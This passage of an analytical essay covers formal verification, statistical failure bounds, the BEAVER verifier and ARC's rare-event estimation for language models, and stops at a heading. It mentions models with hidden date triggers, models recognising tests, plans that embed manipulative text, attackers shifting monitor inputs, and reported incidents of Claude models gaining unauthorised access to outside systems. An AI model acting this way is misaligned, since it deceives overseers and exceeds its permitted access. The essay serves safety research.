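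Dalrymple pursued the idea through the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme set out to develop tools for writing such world models and checking plans against them. In the discussion of *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post about the programme, Dalrymple referred readers to Tegmark and Omohundro's paper for more detail. The government's support is weak evidence that anyone can write a good enough world model for anything much less predictable than a machine.

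AI can now find very long proofs, and it may soon be able to write detailed world models too. But, as Hatfield-Dodds objected, someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. Engineers can compare a model's predictions about a drone with thousands of test flights, but there may be no comparable test for a plan to reform a health system before someone carries it out.

### Whether anyone would pay for the proofs

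A forum post from August 2024 with the same title as Tegmark's talk, *Provably Safe AI*, summarises conversations between Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber about how to put the proposal into practice. Critics of the approach have focused on its practical burden. One commenter replied to the advocate's description that requiring such proofs for every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly make an AI system hopelessly uncompetitive, even after a massive effort to improve verification.

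The advocate's partial answer is that a system that can't prove its actions safe shouldn't take them. Even if that is right, a company that waits for proofs may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and the less careful company would then run most of the systems. A law could remove this disadvantage by holding everyone within its reach to the same requirement, and Tegmark wants to make the most general AI illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds. Competitors in other countries would remain a problem.

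Whether the rule would be ruinous also depends on the kind of proof. Amazon's checks run a billion times a day because every question has the same simple form, such as who may read a file. A drone's shield needs almost no proving in flight, because one proof done in advance covers every state in a region and the drone only has to check that it is still inside. But the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and billions of tokens. An assistant that needed even an hour of proving before each step would be useless for most work.

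The work needed to produce a proof has fallen so quickly since 2024 that a confident prediction about it would be unwise. The commenter's objection is much stronger for specifications and world models, because each new kind of action needs new ones and people have to check them. Human checking hasn't sped up nearly as much as proving. Requiring proofs therefore looks practical for repeated actions with a fixed form, such as opening a valve, granting access to a file or changing a tested piece of code. The commenter is probably right that it isn't practical for everything a general assistant might do.

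### Advice, persuasion and research

Verifying code and controllers doesn't cover much of what people ask language models to do, even if proofs are easy to produce. When a model advises someone to stop taking a medicine, the message may pass through a fully verified program. There is no machine to control, and the harm depends on what the reader does next. A specification could require the software to add a warning or block certain phrases, but it couldn't define which advice is good for which patient.

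Like Dickson's certificate against misinformation, a specification for persuasion would depend on how readers react. It would also have to distinguish a convincing argument from manipulation, and people often disagree about where that line is. Limits on whom a model may contact, or how often, are easy to state and could be worth proving. They restrict how much persuasion takes place, but they don't ensure that any single message is honest.

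Even a system built on proofs could exert similar influence if people read its plans before approving them, because a plan could satisfy its specification and still contain text that sways the reader. One supporter of guaranteed safe AI suggested training the system to prefer simple plans, and to choose evenly among equally simple ones, to leave little room for hidden messages. A critic answered that a system that could still manipulate people indirectly falls short of the assurance that the term "guaranteed safe" implies. In the discussion of *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, another reader worried about a less deliberate failure, in which people reward plans for looking the way they expect a good plan to look.

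Formal verification can cover only part of open-ended research. If a model produces a theorem or an algorithm, a checker can confirm it, as with the recent proofs in Lean. But no checker can determine which experiment a laboratory should run, whether the data support a surprising conclusion, or whether a discovery is safe to publish. A world model doesn't help much either, since researchers do experiments mainly to learn what the world model doesn't yet contain. A laboratory could still use a verified program to keep its equipment within safe temperatures and refuse orders for listed pathogens, but the language model's choice of what to investigate would remain unverified.

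## Bounds on how often a model misbehaves

Even when nobody can prove that a model never gives harmful advice, it is useful to know how often it does. People often confuse three kinds of claim about this rate. A statistical guarantee comes from running the model on a random sample of prompts and counting the failures. A sound bound for one prompt comes from adding up the probabilities the model gives to its possible responses, and chance plays no part in it. An estimate from internals uses the model's weights to predict how often a rare behavior will occur, without proving a limit on the prediction's error.

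### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random from a stated distribution, runs the model on each and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the draws are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the solution is close to p = 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than that, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

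With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003. A service that answers a billion queries a day could then fail 300,000 times a day without contradicting the test. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require three billion clean tests, and a person or a program would have to judge every response. But the bound doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts, so evaluators can use it on even the largest models.

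Researchers have built certification frameworks for language models on this kind of sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues mention, among others, a 2024 framework by Chaudhary and colleagues for certifying bias and a 2025 framework by Wang and colleagues for risks that arise over several conversation turns.

### When the prompts change

A statistical guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the distribution that the evaluator sampled. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in a million contains it. A set of 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, and the resulting bound of 0.0003 will be correct, since the real failure rate is 0.000001. If someone then posts the phrase online and 1% of prompts come to contain it, the failure rate rises to 1%, more than 30 times the bound, although the bound still holds for the original distribution. An attacker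 who uses the phrase in every prompt gets a failure every time.

A weaker bound would still hold if someone could limit how much the distribution changes. If no prompt became more than 100 times as common, the failure rate would be at most 100 times the old bound, or 3%. Nobody can guarantee such a limit for attackers, who look for prompts on which a model fails and may well find some that the test distribution never produces.

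The model itself can also react to a change. Hilton (2025) described, in *Low probability estimation*, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A sample of today's traffic, however large, would not reveal this. An evaluator could put a false date in the prompts, but would first have to suspect that the date mattered.

### Following the likeliest responses

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, gives a result for a single prompt that does not depend on chance. A language model gives every possible response a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER records the responses it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token, so responses with the same beginning share a path.

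The search starts from an empty response with probability 1. At each step, BEAVER picks the likeliest response that it has not yet resolved. If that response is unfinished, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and the tree gets a branch for each. If it is finished, a checking program accepts or rejects it. At any moment,

lower bound = total probability of the accepted responses,

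upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected responses.

The true probability of an acceptable response lies between the two, because the unresolved responses might all turn out acceptable or all unacceptable.

Wadhwa and colleagues work through a toy case in which a user asks for a command that lists every file in a folder, including hidden ones. The check rejects any response that contains "rm", which deletes files, "chmod", which changes who may use them, or the location of the system's list of user accounts. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12, with the remaining 0.13 shared among three other options. BEAVER extends "ls" first, splitting its 0.60 into 0.36 for continuing with "-la", 0.18 for stopping after "ls" and 0.06 for continuing with "-R". It continues until no unresolved option has a probability above 0.08, a limit chosen for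 the example, which takes eight forward passes.

| Response | Probability | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | accepted |
| ls | 0.18 | accepted |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | accepted |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | rejected |
| everything else | 0.33 | unresolved |

The lower bound is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. If a developer requires at least 90% of responses to be acceptable, these bounds don't show whether the prompt meets the requirement.

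Once "rm" or "chmod" has appeared, no later token can remove it, so BEAVER can reject the whole branch at once. Rejecting the two branches, which have a combined probability of 0.17, lowers the upper bound to 0.83 and saves three forward passes. That new upper bound is enough to show that the prompt fails the requirement. This shortcut is sound only if later tokens can't undo a violation, and Wadhwa and colleagues have to assume this for the rules they use to detect insecure code.

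The example also shows that an accepted response may be of little use. Plain "ls" leaves out the hidden files and "echo ~" prints only the name of a folder, but both are accepted because neither contains anything forbidden.

BEAVER extends the most probable unfinished response first, and no other method that extends one response per forward pass can resolve every response above a chosen probability limit in fewer passes. A response can only become less probable as it gets longer, so any such method must extend every unfinished response above the limit, and BEAVER extends only those.

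### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five openly available models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, would reveal email addresses from the Enron archive, write insecure code or continue a text in a toxic way. For each task they used 300 prompts, each with added instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They limited responses to 16 tokens for the email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. They called a prompt safe if at least 90% of the probability went to acceptable responses, risky if less than 90% did, and open if the bounds were too loose to show which.

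| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Of the 3,000 results in the table, 52% are certificates of risk, 14% are certificates of safety and 34% are open. A prompt certified as safe may still produce an unacceptable response one time in ten.

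On toxicity, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based verifier did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code the ratio was only 1.2, and on email addresses the two verifiers reached similar verdicts, although sampling needed 13 times as many passes. BEAVER had a smaller advantage in certifying prompts as safe. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, it certified 74 toxicity prompts, and the sampling verifier certified 64.

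The figure of 7.6 is easy to misread because the sampling verifier isn't an ordinary statistical test. It adds up the probabilities of the different responses it draws, so its bounds are certain, like BEAVER's. Repeated responses add nothing to the sum, which grows slowly if a model can be toxic in thousands of slightly different ways. Ordinary statistics would settle many of these prompts with very few samples. Suppose a model answers a prompt toxically 70% of the time, roughly the average for the three worst models in the table. Ten responses would typically include about seven toxic ones. If the true rate were only 10%, seven or more out of ten would turn up about once in 110,000 tries. An evaluator who is satisfied with high confidence therefore has little need for BEAVER here. BEAVER's advantage is that nobody can attribute its result to an unlucky sample, and a second evaluator can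 confirm it by repeating the calculation.

Wadhwa and colleagues also present BEAVER as a way to find dangerous responses that are too rare for sampling. This is doubtful because BEAVER searches the rarest responses last. To prove that a model fails on a prompt with a probability of at most 0.0003, it would have to find accepted responses totalling 0.9997 of the probability. In the toxicity tests, it left an average of about 22% to 39% unresolved, depending on the model. To save memory, it also set aside up to 1% of the probability each time it extended a response, and counted that as unresolved. By contrast, an evaluator who samples 10,000 responses to the same prompt and finds no failures gets a bound of 0.0003 with 95% confidence.

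Long responses are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a model never gives any token a probability above 0.9. A particular 32-token response then has a probability of at most about 0.034, and a particular 500-token response at most about 10⁻²³. The toxicity tests ignored anything with a probability of 0.001 or less. With that limit, if all the model's responses were longer than about 65 tokens, the search would stop before finishing any of them, and the lower bound would stay at 0. The upper bound could still fall, because the check can sometimes reject a response before it ends. BEAVER is therefore better suited to proving that long responses are risky than to proving that they are safe.

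Other methods of this type leave more out. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, such as those that make up 90% of the probability, and puts all other continuations into one end state that it doesn't examine. If every step keeps exactly 90%, the analysis covers only about 35% of the probability after ten tokens. A finding that biased text has probability zero would apply only to that 35%. BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens, but it widens its bounds to allow for the text they could have led to.

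### Whether this certifies the model

Wadhwa and colleagues remark that sound verification of language models is generally considered infeasible. This is compatible with their own result, because the result covers only a single prompt. Nobody needs a verifier to check an image classifier on a single input, since running the network once gives the answer. But a language model can respond to one prompt in an astronomical number of ways, so a bound that accounts for all of them is a nontrivial theorem about that model. If a user changes a word of the prompt, BEAVER has to rebuild the tree from the beginning.

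The number of parameters hardly affects BEAVER. It needed an average of 511 forward passes per toxicity prompt on the 70-billion-parameter model and 595 on the 12-billion-parameter one. Because BEAVER never bounds a layer's outputs, its success doesn't show that anyone can now verify a large model in the classical sense, for a whole set of prompts.

Wadhwa and colleagues go back to sampling to extend their results to many prompts. They treat their 300 prompts per task as a random sample from a larger collection of attacks, count how many BEAVER certifies as risky, and calculate a confidence interval. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the attacks in the email task are risky for each of the five models. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but its results go as low as 14%, for Qwen3-4B on toxicity. The combined guarantee is statistical and, like any other statistical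 guarantee, stops holding when attackers invent something that wasn't in the collection.

They do much the same for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is too long to explore exhaustively, so they sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and used BEAVER on the answers alone. In the coding task, the draft code in the reasoning was often secure, but for 22% of those chains in one model and 49% in the other, BEAVER certified that the answer was still risky. Anyone who judges a model's safety by reading its reasoning could miss such failures. The method is good at proving them, and one proved failure can be enough to stop a release, but no number of safe prompts proves that the next one will be safe.

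### From proofs to heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation where Hilton works, has given up on proofs about large models but still studies their internals. It agrees with realism about what is infeasible but disagrees about what to do next. ARC had supported the work on compact proofs for toy transformers. In June 2024, its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explained that ARC considered provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because "the notion of proof is too strict".

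The main reason, which also held back the compact proofs, is that a proof has to allow for the worst case of every small error. Suppose 64 such errors, each either +1 or −1, are added together. A proof must allow for a total of 64 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. If the errors are unrelated, their total is typically about 8, but proving that they are unrelated may be extremely hard. Similarly, nearly everyone would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved it.

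What ARC calls a heuristic explanation produces guesses of this kind. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and the guess is then revised. For the toy transformers that pick the largest number in a list, a heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds did. However, the estimate could have been too high or too low, while a valid lower bound can't be higher than the true accuracy.

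The centre also needed a way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and proposed measuring how much surprise remains. Its example is a small logical circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, or 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, lowers the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that half the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half lowers it to 23. Those 23 bits are used to describe the pattern, and no surprise remains. This explanation is also a proof, but the method does not require one.

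### The probability of rare outputs

ARC wants such explanations partly to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turned this into a problem with measurable answers. The task is to estimate how often a small transformer gives a particular token the highest probability of coming next, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never produce an input that makes this happen.

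They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for the search by giving those inputs less weight, so an input the search made 1,000 times more likely counts for a thousandth as much. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's scores for the possible tokens on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of that distribution falls where the rare token scores highest. It can give an estimate even if none of those inputs produces the token. Importance sampling did better, and both did better than simple sampling.

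Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the problem using models with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero, an especially serious error in a safety assessment. One extrapolation method avoids this error by splitting each internal state into two parts and recombining the parts across states, which turns 1,000 observed states into a million artificial ones. But it treats the two parts as independent and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

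Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in stages. It starts from typical internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes new variations of them and repeats. If each of nine stages has a one in ten chance, the combined probability is one in a billion. Under a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, the staged method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the other. Under a measure that penalizes underestimates more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the recombination method for that reason, although overestimating in experiments doesn't guarantee an overestimate next time.

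### Doing better than sampling

In 2025, ARC gave its work a more definite goal, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out. For any network, it hopes to find an explanation that allows estimates at least as accurate as those from sampling, with the same amount of computation. The estimates must come from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. (The 3/n rule depends on random sampling to justify exactly that step.)

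*Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a program that sounds an alarm if three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and the conditions are independent, all three hold with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separate rates takes about three million samples, while observing the combination takes about 10¹⁸. But if a single hidden cause triggers all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A model that had learned to misbehave on a secret signal could contain such a cause.

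The main result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain layered networks without attention, before any training. Their method resembles bound propagation, but it passes an approximate description of the distribution of values from layer to layer, instead of a set that contains them all. The description starts with the averages and how the values vary together, and can add finer corrections for departures from a bell curve.

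In one experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output of a four-layer network would exceed a high threshold. Taking 5,695 random samples is useless for estimating probabilities much below one in 5,695. With about the same amount of computation, the new method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million. They also prove that, for wide enough networks of a fixed depth, a version of the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The theorem is about the average error over random networks with a certain kind of activation function, so it doesn't limit the error for any particular network.

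The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. At a width of 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and between 10 and 100 times better on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often does worse in actual running time anyway, because nobody has seriously optimised it.

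Trained networks are much harder. Training creates patterns in the weights that a method designed for random weights will miss, and those patterns are the reason to examine a trained model. The centre compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. It would start with an explanation of the random network and update it at each step of training, but it hasn't found a general way to do the update. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve the estimates for random networks, calls methods for trained ones the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

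Even very small trained models are hard to explain fully. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. Many of them still lack a full explanation. *AlgZoo* argues that models with a few hundred parameters probably need to become easy for researchers to understand before they can fully understand one with billions.

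*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. It also gives a reason the weights alone may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it would. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, no analysis of the finished model would help. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

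David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that this will work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he points out that the search for explanations would have to find a model's hidden plan to deceive its developers, even if the plan didn't affect the model's performance in training, without wasting effort on countless other patterns that don't affect it either. ARC replied in 2026 that it had much clearer and bolder answers to most of his questions than a year earlier.

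Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that those explanations are practical to find. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding that out within six to twelve months.

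## The charge of abandonment, premise by premise

A critic of the verification field can accept that nobody can prove a whole language model safe and still think that the field chose the wrong targets. Set out as an argument, the charge of abandonment has four premises:

1. The most capable AI systems carry the largest risks.
2. Verified code, verified controllers and statistical bounds do not constrain what those systems do in general use.
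3. Some useful formal assurance about the systems' internals is attainable.
4. The verification field's choice of targets is part of the reason that nobody has this assurance.

If all four premises hold, the field is partly to blame for a lack of assurance where people need it most. Nobody has published the argument in this form. Dolcetti and colleagues come closest, but they don't blame the field for what is missing. Hatfield-Dodds supports the premise about substitutes but rejects the premise about internals. Ladner and Althoff provide some of the best evidence that proofs about internals are attainable, but they don't accuse anyone of neglecting them. The premise about the field's share of the blame is a reconstruction.

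### Where the largest risks are

The worst harm a small controller can cause depends on the machine it controls. The ACAS Xu networks could contribute to a collision, but they can only give one of five pieces of advice. A language model with access to software tools can do damage in many more ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet.

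Catastrophic risk from such models nevertheless appears to be low for now. Some of the best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the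 public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions. Their reasoning still supports the first premise. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it should grow as they improve, unless something else improves too. The margin may already be narrow in one area. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

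### What assurance rests on now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a leading developer offers in place of a proof. It divides the case about misalignment into eight claims, most of them judgements of likelihood. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of how they behave. Other claims concern what would happen if the models were misaligned. These rely on software that searches records of the models' activity, sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block some actions.

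Anthropic also lists ways the assessment could be wrong. Models might have abilities they don't reveal, or might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. In March, METR (2026) had already raised the problem of models recognising tests as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

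These are the gaps that a proof about internals would be best suited to fill. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. A theorem about every input in a stated set removes that opportunity, provided the set includes inputs that look like ordinary use. It would also cover any rare trigger in the set, even one nobody had thought to look for. Developers have named these weaknesses in their own evidence, and more testing of the same kind may not fix them, so the charge does not depend on a taste for mathematical certainty.

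Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

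Neither Anthropic's case nor the main laws on advanced models require formal proof. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing. Tegmark wants a legal requirement for quantitative safety bounds, which would go much further, but neither California nor the European Union has adopted one.

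### A correct program that gives false advice

A hypothetical case shows what the substitutes do not guarantee. A housing charity runs an assistant built on a large language model. Engineers have proved that the surrounding code never crashes, logs every message and shows each tenant only her own documents. A verified permission system prevents the assistant from sending a letter until the tenant confirms it. A tenant uploads an eviction notice dated 3 March, which gives her 14 days to object, and asks for the deadline. The assistant tells her it is 2 April. She objects on 20 March, three days late, and loses her chance to be heard.

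Every theorem held. The assistant read only a document it was allowed to read, sent nothing without permission and logged the conversation. But the engineers had proved nothing about whether its answers were true. With a statistical guarantee, the charity might have known that at most one answer in a thousand was wrong, which would have helped it decide whether to use the assistant. The guarantee would not have prevented this error or let the tenant know that this answer was wrong.

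A realist can rightly reply that a few lines of verified code could prevent this particular mistake. The code would calculate the deadline from the date and the number of days, and the assistant could be required to show that result. The charity should do this. But the same tenant may then ask whether the notice is valid if the landlord misspelled her name, or whether objecting is worth the trouble. To verify those answers too, someone has to foresee each question and find a rule for the right answer. People use a general assistant largely because nobody has done that for most of their questions.

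Would a proof about the model's weights have done better? Suppose the engineers want to prove that the model gives the right deadline for every notice on a standard form, with a period of 1 to 60 days and any date in a given year. That makes 60 × 365 = 21,900 prompts. If the software always picks the most likely token and performs its arithmetic in the same order, they can prove this by running the model on all of them. If the tenant may add 20 tokens of her own, each notice has about 10⁹⁴ versions, and only an argument that uses the model's internals could cover them all. The property is still easy to state, but no current method can prove it for a large model.

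Nobody can write down which answers to the question about whether to object are right, so a proof about weights has no advantage there over a proof about code. The second premise is true of advice like this, but the critics' alternative, verifying internals, would also miss some of what the substitutes miss.

The substitutes also do more than the charge suggests when a model acts through other software. Whether a machine can reach the open internet is a precise question about network configuration, and a correct proof that the test machines could not would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. Verified infrastructure would solve the whole problem, though, only if the configuration was all that went wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of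 the misconfiguration" and later walked the letter back. If the models' conduct was also at fault, they could behave the same way wherever they have legitimate access.

Omohundro takes this idea further. When a reader asked whether he hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he replied that he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. With provable protections built into the hardware, he argued, people could put hard limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself. Those limits would constrain even a model nobody understands. The reader still considered this a partial solution, since a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure. Hardware limits also wouldn't help the tenant, because a model needs very little computing power to give someone the wrong date.

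### Wide and narrow proofs about internals

The third premise is easy to defend if "useful formal assurance" can mean almost anything, and very hard if it means a proof that a model is safe. The charge is persuasive mainly under the second meaning, because critics are worried about what the model will do, but the evidence mostly supports the premise under the first.

Nobody can prove that a general assistant never causes serious harm, because nobody can state that property formally. But proofs about parts of a model are attainable, as Ladner and Althoff's bounds for individual layers show.

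The charge needs something in between, such as a proof that the whole model gives the right deadline for any notice on the form, whatever the tenant adds. Nobody has proved a property like this for GPT-2, let alone for a model that a charity would use, but no known theorem rules out such a proof for a particular trained model. Better bounds and models designed for verification make one more plausible, although the designs tried so far give up too much ability or need too much computing power for a general assistant.

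It is tempting to look for an easier target in the small monitors that developers can attach to a model. Suppose a monitor reads a list h of internal values, calculates the score w·h + b, and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. If an attacker can move h by a distance of at most ε, the alarm is certain to sound whenever

w·h + b > ε‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights w. With a score of 2 and ‖w‖ = 4, the alarm survives any movement shorter than 0.5. This takes one line of algebra, but it is not yet a guarantee about prompts. Someone still has to prove how far a rewording can move h, and for that a verifier has to bound every layer before the monitor.

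Ladner and Althoff are fairly optimistic about extending their own results. They consider verifying stand-ins for other models mainly an engineering task, and they recommend designing language models and their stand-ins with verification in mind. Their optimism is well founded for single layers, but for whole models it rests on a plan that has not yet worked. The third premise is therefore true of narrow proofs and at most plausible for proofs about a model's answers.

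### What more effort would have bought

Even if a useful proof is attainable, the verification field is to blame for its absence only if different choices would have brought it closer. The field is small. The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools, many of them from university groups, and Ladner and Althoff credit one German Research Foundation project for their funding. Few academic groups could pay for what Anthropic did when it looked for further security incidents. It searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

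Some of the missing results could not have come much earlier. The stand-ins that Ladner and Althoff verified were not widely used for language models until about 2023 and 2024, and the training method that tightened their bounds dates from 2025. A determined effort might have produced the same results a year or two sooner.

The bounds on attention are a better example of a lost opportunity. Researchers had verified small transformers by 2020, and in 2026 Huang and colleagues improved on a bound that others had considered optimal. Their improvement was mathematical and did not depend on larger computers or chatbots. If more people had worked on the problem, someone might well have found it years earlier. Tighter bounds alone would still not have made it possible to verify a whole language model, because errors also build up from layer to layer.

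The competition could also have included a language model as small as GPT-2 with little effort. Even if every tool had failed, the benchmark would have shown where they failed and given new researchers something to improve on. The lack of such a benchmark is the clearest case of the field's own choices holding back work on language models.

Those choices also followed demand. Aviation authorities accept formal methods as part of the evidence for aircraft software, so a proof about a controller has a possible user. No developer or regulator was waiting for a proof about a chatbot. A critic can reply that researchers should work on some problems before there is a customer, as the field did with robustness to tiny changes in images, which few companies were asking for.

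The work takes much less effort now because of AI, as Vibecheck showed. Ladner and Althoff also used AI tools to implement their idea, run experiments and write their proofs in Lean. The field could not have counted on such help before 2025.

The fourth premise therefore holds to a limited degree. The field could probably have had tighter bounds, a shared benchmark and some results about single layers by now. There is little reason to think it could have had the assurance that Jurkovic and colleagues found missing. The developers had more influence over that, since they choose how to build the models and have the weights and the computing power to study them.

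### Access to the weights

A verifier that bounds each layer needs the model's weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models. Outside researchers therefore have to work on openly available models, as Ladner and Althoff did. Developers have a safety reason to withhold weights as well as a commercial one. Anthropic counts the security of its weights among the measures that prevent harm, and every copy given to an outside group would be another to protect.

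Even evaluators with unusually good access can't always publish what they see. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. A certificate about closed weights would raise a similar problem, because readers normally need the weights to repeat the check. To address this, an independent evaluator could run the verifier on the developer's machines and publish the property, the assumptions and the result.

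Closed weights don't explain why the proofs are missing today. The weights of the smallest GPT-2 have been public since 2019, and nobody has verified even that model as a whole. If researchers succeed on open models, the main obstacle will become access to closed ones, which is up to their developers.

### Weak certificates and false confidence

Realists can accept that narrow proofs are possible and still argue against producing them. Hatfield-Dodds complains that many papers on formal verification substantially over-claim, but also calls verification an important part of a portfolio of methods. A stronger objection builds on this complaint, though nobody cited here makes it in full. Mathematical proof has an authority that test results lack, and the people who decide whether to release a model may hear only that experts have verified it and never read the conditions attached to the theorem.

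Ladner and Althoff describe an extreme example of an empty certificate. A stand-in that shows the same harmless features for every input would be useless. But a verifier could prove that all of its top features survive every rewording, so it would get a perfect score even if the model were dangerous. A developer who trained a stand-in only to raise that score might end up with something similar.

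Their bound on the stand-in's error blocks this trick, since a stand-in that ignores its input will be far from the model on most inputs. False confidence is a danger with every kind of evidence. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and crude to establish much. METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere. A certificate at least specifies a set of inputs, a property and a list of assumptions, and a critic can attack each separately. Cotra wants more safety claims that outsiders can confirm or refute, and a properly stated certificate is such a claim.

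The objection still matters in practice. Calling a model "verified" because someone has bounded one of its layers would be misleading, and a law that made such bounds a condition of release would reward developers for proving whatever is easiest. Neither problem is a reason for researchers to avoid the proofs, if they state the limits as prominently as the result.

### Time spent on proofs

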